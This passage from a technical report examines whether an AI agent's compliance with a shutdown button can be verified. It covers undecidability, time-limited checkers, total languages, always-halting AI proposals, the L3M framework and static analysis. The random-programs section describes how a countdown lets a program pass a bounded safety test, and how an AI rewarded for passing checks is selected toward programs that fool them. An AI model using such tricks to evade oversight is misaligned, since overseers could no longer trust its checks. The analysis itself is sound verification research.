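Halting is also decidable for some systems with unlimited memory, if the program can use that memory only in restricted ways. A pushdown system has finitely many control states and a stack of unlimited height, and it can read and change only the top of the stack. It models a program with a fixed set of small variables and unlimited recursion. The button program can be modeled this way if it closes files in the reverse order of opening them. If the number of files has no cap, the program can't meet a fixed deadline on every run, but an algorithm can still determine that it always halts.

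The whole state may never recur, since the stack can keep growing. But there are only finitely many combinations of control state and top symbol, so an endless run must repeat one of them without the stack dropping below that symbol in between. Nothing deeper in the stack affected that stretch of the run, so the program will repeat it forever. An algorithm can find which combinations repeat this way and which of those can occur after the button is pressed.

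Adding a second stack makes halting undecidable, because two stacks can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape. So do two unlimited counters, if the program can test each for zero. Systems with any number of counters but no zero test are called Petri nets, and an algorithm can in principle decide whether one always terminates. Tools for analysing Petri nets compete every year, and *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlock among the properties they check.

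Finite memory makes the question decidable for a single machine, but not always for a design that must work at every memory size. Emerson and colleagues note that for many families of similar systems, the question about all sizes reduces to a single finite case. This is not true of every family. Suppose program C runs on a machine with *n* bits of memory, and if memory runs out, it abandons the simulation of M but keeps testing the button. For any given *n*, a search can decide whether C obeys its button. But C obeys it for every *n* exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether C obeys its button at all *n*.

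Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the same point using Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about statements that are true in all finite structures. He argues against a proposal by Melo and colleagues to make alignment decidable by building AI systems only from finite machines that are guaranteed to halt. He grants that exhaustive search, though possibly intractable, decides the question for one fixed structure, but replies that an AI system needs a guarantee across every configuration it might modify itself into. This is a good objection to certifying a program for all future hardware, but a weak one when the verifier knows which machine the program will run on and will check again before moving it.

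### Why a time limit doesn't make checking fast

One can also limit time and ask only what the program does within T steps. Running it for T steps answers the question, but if T is a trillion, one would like a faster answer from reading the code. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program.

Suppose D is a checker that takes a program and a number T, and always correctly determines whether the program halts within T steps of a press in the first round. Now write a program *d* that does the following when someone presses the button:

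1. Run D on the text of *d* itself and on T.
2. If D returns "yes", loop forever. If D returns "no", halt.

A program can obtain its own text by a standard construction. If D answers early enough for *d* to halt before its deadline, the answer is wrong, because *d* never halts after a "yes" and halts in time after a "no". D can be right only if it answers "no" and takes so long that *d* misses its deadline. This is the program G from the proof about the halting problem, with a time limit added.

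The program *d* contains D, whose length is fixed, and the number T, which takes about log₂ T bits to write. Writing t_D for the running time of D, the result for large T is

$$t_D(d,\,T) \;\ge\; \frac{T}{c},$$

where *c* depends on D and on how efficiently one program can run another, but not on T. For a limit of a trillion steps, the number adds only 40 bits to *d*, and checking *d* takes on the order of a trillion steps. In the worst case, then, an always-correct check costs about as much as a test run. A requirement about presses in each of the first N rounds takes N such runs for each input.

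Pérez-Acle applies this to finite machines by setting T to 2^*m*, the number of states of a machine with *m* bits. This doesn't prove that checking such machines takes 2^*m* steps, because the program that forces the checker to take about that long has to run the checker, and although its text is short, it may need more than *m* bits of memory to do so. Pessimism about checking *m*-bit machines therefore still depends on the assumption that P differs from PSPACE. He does prove that a checker that is right about every *m*-bit program must itself use nearly *m* bits of memory or more, since otherwise one of those programs could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts.

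He also built the opposing programs and ran them. For each combination of eight checkers and eight limits T, from 8 to 1,024 steps, he generated a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, with a forbidden operation in place of the endless loop. The checker that simulates the program for all T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One of them simulates for T/2 steps, and its opposing program performs the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3. Another searches the text for the forbidden operation, and a third flips a coin. The opposing programs were a few hundred characters long at every limit.

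The theorem has two large gaps. It doesn't cover average running time, so a checker could be fast on every program anyone is likely to write and slow only on *d* and similar programs. It also assumes that the checker always answers yes or no. A checker that may return "unknown" can do so immediately for *d* without being wrong.

### Random programs

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle randomly generated 2.2 million programs for a simple register machine, a model computer whose memory is a few whole numbers. The sample had 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, using three registers and constants from 0 to 7. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and passed it if the forbidden operation had not occurred. This corresponds to checking the rule against outside action after the press, and does not directly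 test whether a program eventually shuts down.

Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden operation. These are the shares of them that the test wrongly passed:

| Horizon | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | from 0% at length 4 to 30.2% at length 24 |
| 16 steps | up to 2.9% |
| 32 steps | up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | two programs in total |
| 128 steps or more | none |

Most violations came early. The median violation occurred between steps 2 and 6 for every program length, and even among the longest programs 99% of violations had occurred by step 21. In a separate test of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, with two registers and the constants 0 and 1, every violation occurred by step 6.

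He labelled a program safe only if he had proof, for example that it had halted or returned to an earlier state. He left out programs he could not classify either way. This was careful, but it removed the programs whose behaviour is hardest to predict, so "none missed at 128 steps" applies only to the programs he could classify.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". This is fair for the programs he sampled, but it takes very little cleverness to write a program unlike them. A program that counts down from *d* before performing the forbidden operation performs it at step 2*d* + 3. Counting down from 63 is therefore enough to pass the 128-step test, and counting down from a billion passes any test that most people would be willing to run. The random programs could use constants only up to 7, so a single countdown in one of them ends by step 17, which partly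 explains why the violations came early.

Code can also fool the check without its author intending it. At length 24, about 1.6% × 30.2% of random programs, or roughly one in 200, perform the forbidden operation and still pass the 8-step test. A system that wrote such programs at random and kept the first one that did both would need about 200 attempts. An AI system whose training rewards it for passing the check, and also for some result that the forbidden operation happens to bring about, is under the same kind of selection but has a much better search method. It doesn't need a model of the checker to find such programs. Because the selection favours programs that fool the check, the rate at which random programs fool it is a poor guide to how often the AI system's programs will.

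Even without selection, the random population is weak evidence about code that agents write. Real programs are far longer than 24 instructions, and in the simulation the share missed at a horizon of 8 rose steadily with length. Real programs also contain long delays for innocent reasons, such as monthly jobs, expiring passwords and counters that overflow. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after about 248 days. Pérez-Acle warns that his figures do not estimate how deployed agents behave or how common adversarial programs are, and that sampling the programs differently would give different rates.

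The countdown defeats a test that passes every program that has behaved so far, but not a check that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. The budget theorem allows such a check to be fast, provided that it also rejects some harmless programs.

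## Can we use a language in which every program halts?

A compiler can reject every program it can't prove safe. In a total language, every program the compiler accepts halts on every input. The compiler needs only the program's text to check this, which doesn't contradict Rice's theorem because the compiler also rejects some programs that halt. How useful such a language is depends on how much the compiler rejects and on whether programmers can use the language to write an agent that keeps running until someone presses the button.

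### Loops with a fixed count

In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a small total language called LOOP. Its variables hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, with no limit on size. A program can copy one variable to another, add 1 to a variable, set it to 0, or repeat a block of instructions. The instruction `LOOP X` repeats the block below it as many times as the value of X when the loop begins. Changing X inside the block doesn't change the count, so this program doubles X and stops:

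```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

Every LOOP program halts. A program without loops executes each instruction once. A loop repeats its block a fixed number of times, so it halts if the block does, and the same reasoning covers loops inside loops.

LOOP programs can still multiply, take powers and find the *x*th prime, and Meyer and Ritchie remark that it takes a fairly careful analysis to discover a function these programs cannot compute. But LOOP programs can't run an open-ended search. For example, one can check the even numbers up to X for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but it can't keep looking until it finds one.

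A program that is guaranteed to halt can still clean up badly. The faulty button program, for example, opens a new log file each time it closes a file. A LOOP version would have eventual shutdown but keep this bug. It would count the open files when the clean-up begins, say five, make five passes, and halt with five log files still open.

### Recursion on smaller pieces

In a functional language, a program is a set of equations that define functions, and a function repeats work by calling itself. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) argued that such languages should accept only functions that halt, mainly because this makes proofs simpler. A proof could then assume that *e* − *e* = 0 for any numeric expression *e*, which fails if computing *e* never ends. He called this approach "strong" or "total" functional programming, and titled a later paper *Total Functional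 Programming*.

His central rule is that a function may call itself only on a part of the argument it received. This is called structural recursion. The clean-up code of the button program follows the rule if it works through a list of open files:

```
closeAll []            = done
closeAll (file : rest) = close file, then closeAll rest
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `file : rest` is a list split into its first item and the remainder. The function calls itself only on the remainder, so the compiler accepts it. If a programmer changed the last call to `closeAll (log : rest)` to add a new log file to the list, the compiler would reject the function, because `log : rest` is not a part of the original list. The compiler catches this bug, whereas the LOOP version only kept it from running forever.

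The rule also rejects functions that obviously halt. Turner's example is a fast way to compute *x* to the power *n*:

```
pow x n = 1                          if n = 0
        = x * pow (x * x) (n / 2)    if n is odd
        = pow (x * x) (n / 2)        otherwise
```

The division rounds down, so *n* soon reaches 0, and even the millionth power takes only 21 calls. But the only part of *n* that the rule lets a function call itself on is *n* − 1, and *n*/2 is usually smaller than that. To follow the rule, Turner first converts *n* into a list of binary digits and then recurses on that list, which takes the same number of multiplications. The rule also excludes quicksort, because it sorts newly built lists that are not parts of the original, but it allows a tree-based sort that makes exactly the same comparisons.

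Turner found that about 80% of the algorithms he ordinarily wrote already followed the rule. He conjectured that the others could be rewritten without becoming slower, though he had trouble finding a natural version of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. This was one expert's experience with his own programs, so it is weak evidence about code in general.

He also described a method that, in his words, "wins no prizes for elegance" but works whenever one can compute an upper limit on the number of calls. The function gets an extra argument that starts at this limit and falls by one with each call. This is risky for clean-up code, because the function has to return something when the count reaches 0, even if it hasn't finished. If each call closes one file and the limit is 100, a program with 200 open files halts with 100 still open.

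Restricting recursion isn't enough, because some data types let a program loop forever without a recursive definition. Suppose a type `silly` consists of functions that take a `silly` value and return a number, each wrapped in a label `Silly`. Now define `f (Silly g) = g (Silly g)`. The right-hand side doesn't mention `f`, yet computing `f (Silly f)` leads back to `f (Silly f)`. Turner's language therefore prohibits such types. It also defines a result for every basic operation, including 0 / 0, which equals 0.

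Rocq, Agda and Lean, three languages used for both programs and mathematical proofs, accept more functions. They accept structural recursion automatically, and other recursion given a proof that each call lowers some measure that cannot fall forever. For `pow` the measure is *n*, because *n*/2 is less than *n* whenever *n* is above 0, and Lean can usually find such a simple proof by itself. Such a measure is called a ranking function, and analysers for ordinary languages look for one too. No such proof is known for a function that follows the Collatz rule until it reaches 1, so these checkers would reject it even if the conjecture is true.

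### An agent that runs until someone stops it

An agent that waits for a button press can't be an ordinary function in a total language, since it would run forever if nobody pressed the button. Operating systems raise the same problem because they turn an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses. Turner's solution was to separate data, which is always finite, from codata, which may be infinite. The compiler accepts a program with endless output if it produces the next piece of output before it calls itself again. Telford and Turner's *Ensuring Termination in ESFP* calls this requirement productivity, and their compiler has to enforce it along with the rule for recursion.

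Productivity guarantees that every response arrives after finitely many steps, but not that the stream ends. A productive program could respond to the button by printing "still working" once a second forever.

The usual arrangement avoids this by putting the only endless loop in a few fixed lines and writing everything else in a total language:

```
1  repeat forever:
2      if pressed():
3          cleanup(state)
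4          halt
5      state = step(state, new_input())
```

The function `step` does one piece of the agent's work and returns the new state, and `new_input()` immediately returns whatever input has arrived. An AI system may replace `step` and `cleanup` any number of times, as long as the compiler accepts the new versions, but the five lines stay as they are.

To prove eventual shutdown, suppose someone presses the button while `step` is running. Because `step` is total, it returns, and the loop goes back to line 2. The test is now true, so the program runs `cleanup`, which is also total, and reaches line 4. If the press comes just after the test, the program runs `step` once more and then halts in the same way. The proof doesn't depend on the code inside `step` or `cleanup`, so it doesn't have to be repeated when that code changes.

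It assumes that `pressed()` and `new_input()return` promptly and correctly, that `step` does not wait for the outside world, and that nothing changes the five lines. The loop collects the input itself so that `step` doesn't have to wait for it. If a remote server never replies, `step` receives an empty input and carries on.

The compiler rejects two of the three faulty button programs from the start of the report: the one that runs an unlimited Goldbach search as a task step, and the one whose clean-up keeps adding log files to its list. Totality alone doesn't exclude the third, in which a software update overwrites the button test, because a function that overwrites something and returns is still total. To exclude it, the language must also prevent `step` from writing to the program's own code. A purely functional language does this, because `step` can only return a new state.

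### How long the operator waits

Totality says nothing about speed. If each task step takes at most 10,000 machine instructions, and the clean-up takes 50 for each of at most 200 files, then the longest wait is

$$10{,}000 + 50 \times 200 = 20{,}000$$

instructions, plus about 10 for the button test and the halt. On a machine that executes a billion instructions per second, this is 20 microseconds. But the two limits, 10,000 instructions and 200 files, are extra facts that someone has to prove. A step that rereads a log of everything the agent has done is total, yet it takes longer every round, and a program with such a step has no fixed deadline.

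For LOOP programs, one can read a time limit directly from the text. Meyer and Ritchie proved that if a program has *k* instructions, with loops nested at most *n* deep, and its largest input is *x*, its running time is at most

$$\underbrace{f_n(f_n(\cdots f_n}_{k\ \text{times}}(x)\cdots)), \qquad f_1(x) = 2x, \quad f_2(x) = 2^x,$$

where *f*₃(*x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below, and later functions in the series grow faster still. The doubling program has three instructions and one loop, so its limit is 8*x*. It actually takes *x* steps, if one counts only the instructions that change a variable, as they do.

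The limit is already useless for programs with two nested loops. Meyer and Ritchie give a seven-instruction subtraction program that takes 120 steps to subtract 10 from 10. The limit for this input is the result of applying *f*₂ to 10 seven times, and the second application already gives a number with 309 digits. Some programs do take this long. Meyer and Ritchie observe that a program whose best limit is *f*₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because on inputs above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way.

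A programmer who needs `step` to finish by a deadline can use Turner's countdown. The programmer gives `step` a count that falls with every call and has it return its unfinished work as part of the state when the count reaches 0, so that the next round can continue from there. If each call takes at most 20 instructions and the count starts at 500, no step takes more than 10,000 instructions, whatever the agent is working on.

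### What a total language leaves out

No total language of the kind described so far can express its own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and runs it. Suppose a total language L had an interpreter I, so that I(*p*, *x*) is the result of running program *p* on input *x*. Then we could also write this function in L:

$$d(p) = I(p, p) + 1.$$

I(*d*, *d*) is by definition the result of running *d* on its own text, so we get *d*(*d*) = *d*(*d*) + 1, which no number satisfies. In Python, the same definition causes no contradiction, because the program runs forever on its own text. In L, the program has to halt, so the interpreter can't be written in L.

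Yet the interpreter always halts, because every program it runs does. L therefore leaves out at least one halting program, and extending L to include it produces a new language with the same gap. The argument about interpreters has a known exception. System F-omega is total yet has a self-interpreter, as Chris Pressey points out in Esolang's *Category talk:Total* (2020). The interpreter's input carries the type of the program it represents, and the type checker rejects the argument's step of feeding a program its own text.

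Turner thought programmers could accept this. They can write an interpreter for L in a stronger total language, an interpreter for that language in a still stronger one, and so on. They can also write a compiler for L in L itself, which matters more in practice. An agent whose task steps are written in L can test new L programs before adopting them, as long as it fixes the number of execution steps in advance. This works because running a program for 10,000 steps is a loop with a fixed count.

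A second cost is length. Manuel Blum proved in *On the size of machines* (1967) that some functions have a short program in an ordinary language but only enormously long ones in a total language. Choose any computable function *f*, such as *f*(*n*) = 2*ⁿ*, to say how much longer. Then write an ordinary program *p* that does the following:

1. Find its own length and apply *f* to it, which gives a number N.
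2. List all programs of L with at most N characters, and number them from 1 to *r*.
3. If the input is a number *i* between 1 and *r*, run program *i* on input *i* and return the result plus 1. On any other input, return 0.

Step 3 always halts because L is total. Its result differs from the output of program *i* on input *i*, so no program of L with at most N characters computes the same function as *p*. Some longer program of L does, because the function is a table of *r* numbers followed by zeros, and any reasonable language can express a finite table. But if *p* has 1,000 characters, every version of it in L has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ characters, so nobody could write one down.

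This matters less for shutdown than it may seem, because the programs that become vastly longer in L also run for too long to be useful after a button is pressed. A program in L can imitate *p* one step at a time if it first computes an upper limit on the number of steps *p* takes. If a short L program could compute such a limit, there would be a short L version of *p*, and we have just seen that none exists. So *p* must run for more steps than any number that a short L program can compute.

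Turner's language can express nearly everything that ordinary work requires. A result of Kurt Gödel shows that it can express every function that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove to be total. The drawback programmers notice is that they have to rewrite functions like `pow` or find proofs that these functions end.

### What stays undecidable

Halting is only one semantic property, and most of the others remain undecidable even if every program halts. The earlier program B responds to a press in round *n* by simulating M for *n* steps, and loops forever if M has halted by then. If we replace the endless loop with an instruction to send an email, B halts after every press, because simulating M for *n* steps is a loop with a fixed count. But B now obeys the rule against outside action exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can decide this for every M, or even confirm every case in which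 B complies.

Deciding whether there is a shutdown deadline that a program always meets is no easier. Let each task step advance M by one step until M halts, and after that let each task step open one more file and leave it open. Each step is short, and the clean-up is the accepted function `closeAll`. If M never halts, the program always meets a suitable deadline. If M halts, the number of open files grows without limit, so for any deadline, a late enough button press leaves `closeAll` too many files to close in time.

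Eventual shutdown becomes undecidable again if task steps can change the outer loop. As in program C, each task step could simulate one step of M and disable the button test once M has halted, in this case by overwriting `pressed()`. Every task step halts, but the program responds to every press only if M never halts. An agent that updates its own software therefore needs a rule about which parts it may replace, and the compiler has to check each replacement for `step` before the loop runs it.

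Meyer and Ritchie found the same limit inside LOOP. Their bounds on running time can be far too high, for example when a program sets T to 0 and then puts a long computation inside `LOOP T`, where it never runs. They proved that for programs with loops nested three or more deep, no algorithm can always determine whether the running time belongs to a lower level than the one given by the nesting. For example, a program can simulate M for *x* steps and, if M has halted, do something that takes *f*₃(*x*) steps. Its running time belongs to a lower level exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that could always determine the level would also solve the halting problem.

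Total languages make violations easier to find. For ordinary programs, no procedure can confirm every violation of a property such as "returns the square of its input", because a program might violate it by running forever. A total program always returns something, so testing it on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find any wrong answer.

### AI systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole AI systems. They treat alignment as a property that can be tested by a "judge" function, which takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. They argue that AI systems should always halt, because it would then be possible to compute whether the judge returns true for every output. This is the proposal that Gumbau Mezquita argued against.

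A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication. A language model makes one such pass for each token, or piece of text, and could go on forever without producing the token that ends its answer. Developers therefore set a maximum number of tokens. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, in an outer loop that may have no maximum, and Melo and colleagues recognise that this loop removes the guarantee of halting.

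They propose two ways to restore it. One is a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. The other is an absorbing final state, which the system always reaches after finitely many steps and which no later input can make it leave. For example, a hidden parameter could replace all the model's outputs with a fixed final value after enough iterations.

Either method gives eventual shutdown even if the system has no button. Whenever someone asks it to stop, it will halt once the count runs out. If the count allows a month of work, though, the operator may have to wait a month, and an agent that is supposed to run indefinitely needs someone to renew the count. Melo and colleagues also suggest scoring the system's results with

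$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where R is the reward for reaching state *s*, and C is a cost that rises with time *t* until it exceeds every possible reward. They describe this as a guarantee of halting, but it only makes stopping the option with the better score. A system that searches forever for the best action, or calculates the score incorrectly, will keep running.

Their larger claim, that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, is true if the input's length is limited. An input of at most L bits can take only finitely many values, so an algorithm can run the system on each one, wait for it to halt, and apply the judge. Melo and colleagues note that inputs of exactly L bits require 2ᴸ runs. Twelve characters of ordinary text are 96 bits, and at a billion runs per second the check would take about 2.5 trillion years. They suggest limiting the amount of checking to something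 like 2⁸⁰, which they call tractable. At the same speed, that would take 38 million years, or 38 years with a million machines.

Without a limit on the input, the claim is false. A program can read an input of *n* symbols, simulate M for *n* steps, and return a forbidden output if M has halted. This program halts on every input, but it is aligned exactly when M never halts.

The claim still holds if a counter stops the system after T steps whatever the input. The question is then decidable, because only the first T input symbols can affect the result. If the count may grow with the input, as it does in LOOP, the counterexample applies. It also applies if the system always reaches an absorbing state, but with no fixed limit on how many steps that takes.

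### Agents that write Lean programs

Some AI agents already write code in a restricted language. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software that runs teams of AI agents and lets them add to their own tools. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps, such as searching every file in a folder for unfinished work, can write them as a Lean program. If the program passes certain checks, the agent can use it as a tool after its next restart.

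Lean is total only if the programmer avoids the features that bypass its checks. A programmer can mark a function `partial`, and Lean will then run it without a proof that it halts. The outer loop of a button program needs this or something similar, since it may run forever. Proofs remain reliable because they can't use anything about what a partial function computes. A function marked `unsafe` is exempt from more of the rules. A programmer can also attach code in another language, such as C, to a Lean definition. The compiled program will run that code instead, and a proof that the Lean version halts doesn't apply to it.

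Other languages have similar exceptions. Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) let a programmer switch off the termination check, and Idris accepts functions that may run forever unless the programmer tells it to reject them. A commenter on the forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source code* gives Idris and Coq as languages in which every program that passes the type checker halts, but this holds only when termination checking is on. A gatekeeper therefore has to check which features a program and its libraries use.

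L3M checks for most of these. An agent's program must be a single expression with no recursion of its own, and it may not use anything partial, unsafe or implemented in native code. It can repeat something only by calling existing functions, such as one that visits every item in a list. These rules leave little room for an endless computation inside the program.

Even so, L3M doesn't guarantee that programs halt. Eisenach and colleagues introduced the restrictions to control what a program may do, and they say explicitly that they don't defend against denial of service, which includes programs that use up time or memory. A program can fetch web pages, start other agents and wait for those agents to finish. Lean's termination checker treats each such request as a single operation, however long the reply takes. An agent's budget limits the number of calls to a language model, but not the time,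 and a session may have no budget.

The design resembles the fixed outer loop. One process handles all incoming events, including messages from the human operator, and tools run outside it, so it can respond while a slow tool is still running. The system also prevents an agent's programs from doing what the faulty software update did. A program can write only to places its agent already has permission to change, and these don't include the records that set those permissions. But the main theorems about L3M concern permissions, budgets, review and undoing changes, not halting.

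Eisenach and colleagues also measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents. With three attempts at each task, agents with access to a command line solved 41.7%. Agents limited to tools whose effects L3M could undo or had bounded in advance solved 27.0%, or 24.3% if they couldn't write their own programs. The last two figures differ by one task, which is too little to tell whether self-written programs help. Claude Code, a commercial system running the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. Some of that gap is due to L3M being new and untuned, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of requiring programs to halt.

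The checks themselves are also only partly proved correct. Eisenach and colleagues have a proof that every function an accepted program names directly is on the permitted list, but they rely on tests and informal argument for the functions that those functions use in turn and for the process of loading a program. During loading, Lean can execute code while it is still checking the file, so L3M inspects the program's form before Lean processes it further.

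## What can an analyser certify if it may answer "unknown"?

Like the compiler of a total language, an analyser for an ordinary language such as C can avoid approving bad programs by declining to approve some good ones. It approves a program if it can prove that the program halts after every press, and otherwise it answers "unknown". Rice's theorem rules out neither the analyser nor the compiler. An analyser that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. How many good programs an analyser approves depends mostly on engineering, although there is a limit that engineering can't remove.

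### The admission condition

Someone who decides which programs may run doesn't need a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle describes what such a gatekeeper does need using three sets. P contains the permitted programs, which here are those with eventual shutdown. O is the part of P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, for example because a contract promises to run those programs. A contains the programs the gatekeeper actually admits. The condition is

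$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The right-hand half, A ⊆ P, is soundness. The left-hand half, O ⊆ A, is weaker than completeness, which would require A = P. The gatekeeper may therefore admit or refuse any program that is in P but not in O.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a decision can meet this condition if and only if some decidable set contains O and lies within P. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting forever, the set need only be confirmable. When O is all of P, neither kind of gatekeeper exists for eventual shutdown, because compliance is not even confirmable. But if O contains only programs built from the fixed outer loop of the last section, with a `step` and a `cleanup` that a total language's compiler accepts, the gatekeeper can admit exactly those programs by comparing five lines of text and running the compiler.

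Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gatekeeper uses random bits, never admits a forbidden program, and admits every obligatory one with nonzero probability. Any admission happens after finitely many coin flips, so a deterministic procedure can try all finite sequences of flips and admit a program once one of them leads to admission.

Letting an analyser answer "unknown" on many programs doesn't help either if it must still certify the hard ones. In Pérez-Acle's example, every program comes in two copies, one tagged mandatory and the other optional. The analyser may answer "unknown" on half of the permitted copies, but certifying all the permitted copies tagged mandatory would still confirm every permitted program.

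The lists that are easiest to check exclude many safe programs. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", Pérez-Acle tried admitting a finite model only if the operation appears nowhere in it. The resulting list included 71.9% of the safe models with three states, 47.3% of those with five, and no unsafe models. The safe models it excluded all contain the operation but can never reach it. Undecidability does not cause this loss, since an exhaustive search classifies all these models correctly.

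More careful sound methods do better, at least on tiny programs. On the 483,641 register-machine programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle's methods certified 98.2% for safety and were never wrong. To do this for larger programs, an analyser has to work out, without running the program on every input, which states it can reach.

### Ranges instead of values

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general method for this, in 1977. The analyser runs the program on descriptions that each cover many states. In the simplest version, it describes each variable by an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value. The description must cover every state the program can reach, but it may also cover others. If no covered state is bad, the program can't reach a bad state. If one is bad, the program may or may not be able to reach it, so the analyser answers "unknown".

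Let *n* be the number of open files when the button program starts its clean-up, and suppose it is at most 100:

```
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
halt
```

| Point in the program | Range of *n* |
|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 to 100 |
| After the test `n > 0` succeeds | 1 to 100 |
| After closing one file | 0 to 99 |
| Back at the test, combined with the starting range | 0 to 100 |
| After the test fails | 0 |

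The combined range is the same as the starting range, so another pass would add nothing. A single pass has covered every run, including those that go round the loop 100 times. The analysis proves that no file is open if the program reaches `halt`, but not that the program reaches it.

In the faulty version, each pass also opens a log file. If the clean-up starts with 1–100 open files, closing a file lowers the range to 0–99, and opening the log raises it back to 1–100. The range never includes 0 at the test, so the test never fails, and the analyser has proved that the program can't reach `halt`.

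If every task step opens a file, the range of *n* in the outer loop is first 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and it keeps growing, so the analysis would never finish. The Cousots' solution, called widening, is to set an upper limit to infinity when it keeps rising. The resulting range, 0 to ∞, is stable, and the clean-up analysis that starts from it still ends with *n* = 0.

Widening can lose information needed to prove a deadline. Suppose a task step opens a file only if fewer than 100 are open. Plain widening still gives a range of 0 to ∞ for the number of open files, and another pass doesn't correct it, because the range now includes numbers above 100 and the step leaves those unchanged. An analyser that needs the cap of 100 to prove the deadline of 3,010 steps must then answer "unknown". One remedy is to try constants from the program's text before infinity. Here the range 0 to 100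 is stable, which gives the analyser the cap.

Intervals also treat each variable separately, which makes a sound analyser reject this safe button program:

```
1  repeat forever:
2      if pressed():
3          free = 100 - n
4          if n + free != 100: loop forever
5          while n > 0:
6              close one file; n = n - 1
7          halt
8      do_task_step()
```

The consistency check on line 4 is redundant. The sum is always 100, so the program never enters the endless loop. But the analyser tracks only the range of each variable. Both `n` and `free` range from 0 to 100, so it computes a range of 0 to 200 for their sum and can't rule out a value other than 100. An analyser that also tracks linear equations between variables would derive `n + free = 100` after line 3 and could approve the program. It would need more time and memory, and would still fail on programs whose safety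 depends on, for example, a product of two variables.

### Ranking functions

To prove that a loop ends, an analyser can look for a ranking function, as Lean does for recursive functions. Turing used one in 1949 to prove that a program for computing factorials halts. For a loop whose passes each lead from a state *s* to a state *s′*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, define a ranking function as a function *f* with

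$$f(s) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(s) > f(s')$$

for every pass. If the values of *f* are whole numbers, a loop that starts with *f* = 5 can make at most six passes.

The number of open files, *n*, is a ranking function for the clean-up loop, since every pass starts with at least one file open and leaves one fewer. Interval analysis shows that *n* is at most 100, so the loop makes at most 100 passes. In the faulty version *n* doesn't fall, and no other ranking function exists because the loop never ends.

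Every deterministic program that halts has a ranking function, namely the number of passes it still has to make. This doesn't help anyone find one. Analysers usually fix a form in advance, such as *f* = *ax* + *by* + *c*, and have a solver search for suitable numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Li and colleagues give a short loop for which this form is not enough:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
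```

We can read *x* as the number of open files and *y* as the number the next pass closes. If *y* is negative, the pass opens files instead, perhaps to save unfinished work. Starting from *x* = 3 and *y* = −2, the number of open files goes from 3 to 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. The loop always ends, because *y* eventually becomes positive and *x* then falls by more each time.

To see that no linear function works, compute how much *f* falls in one pass:

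$$f(x,y) - f(x-y,\;y+1) = ay - b.$$

This must be positive for every *y*, since *y* can start anywhere. If *a* is not 0, some very large or very negative *y* makes it negative. If *a* is 0, then *b* must be negative, so *f* = *by* + *c* drops below 0 when *y* is large, although *x* may still be positive and the loop still running.

Two functions used in turn do work. While *y* is 0 or less, −*y* is at least 0 and falls by one per pass, and *x* may change in any way. Once *y* is positive, it stays positive, and *x* then falls by at least 1 per pass. The pair (−*y*, *x*) is a two-phase ranking function. In general, a multiphase ranking function is a list of functions in which each pass lowers one that is still at least 0, while all the earlier ones are negative and stay negative.

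Another common form compares lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose each pass of a clean-up either writes one waiting message to disk or closes one file, and closing a file can produce any finite number of new messages. Neither the number of messages nor the total of files and messages falls on every pass, but the pair (files, messages) always falls in dictionary order, because either the number of files drops, or it stays the same and the number of messages drops. The clean-up therefore ends, but the pair gives no limit on the number of passes unless something limits the new messages.

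These arguments treat variables as whole numbers of unlimited size, whereas a C program's variables have a fixed size. A loop that increases *i* while *i* ≤ *n* ends for every whole number *n*. But with unsigned 32-bit variables and *n* = 4,294,967,295, the largest value that fits, *i* goes back to 0 after reaching *n* and the loop never ends. Li and colleagues leave overflow to a separate check, which a proof of shutdown also needs.

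### From loops that end to programs that obey a button

A termination prover cannot check the button program directly, because the program's outer loop is supposed to run forever if no one presses the button. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (2026) describes a way around this for requirements of the form "if this happens, that eventually follows". LTL (linear temporal logic) is a version of the notation that model checkers use.

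The method combines the program with a small automaton that detects violations. For eventual shutdown, the automaton would mark every state after the button press in which the program hasn't halted. A run violates the requirement exactly when it passes through marked states forever. The analyser therefore has to prove that no run does this, and it can ignore runs in which nobody presses the button. To prove a violation, the tool LoAT searches for a reachable cycle that never ends and contains a marked location.

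The paper compares tools on 318 C programs. One of its requirements is that whenever *x* is below −5, it eventually becomes positive, which has the same form as a requirement for eventual shutdown.

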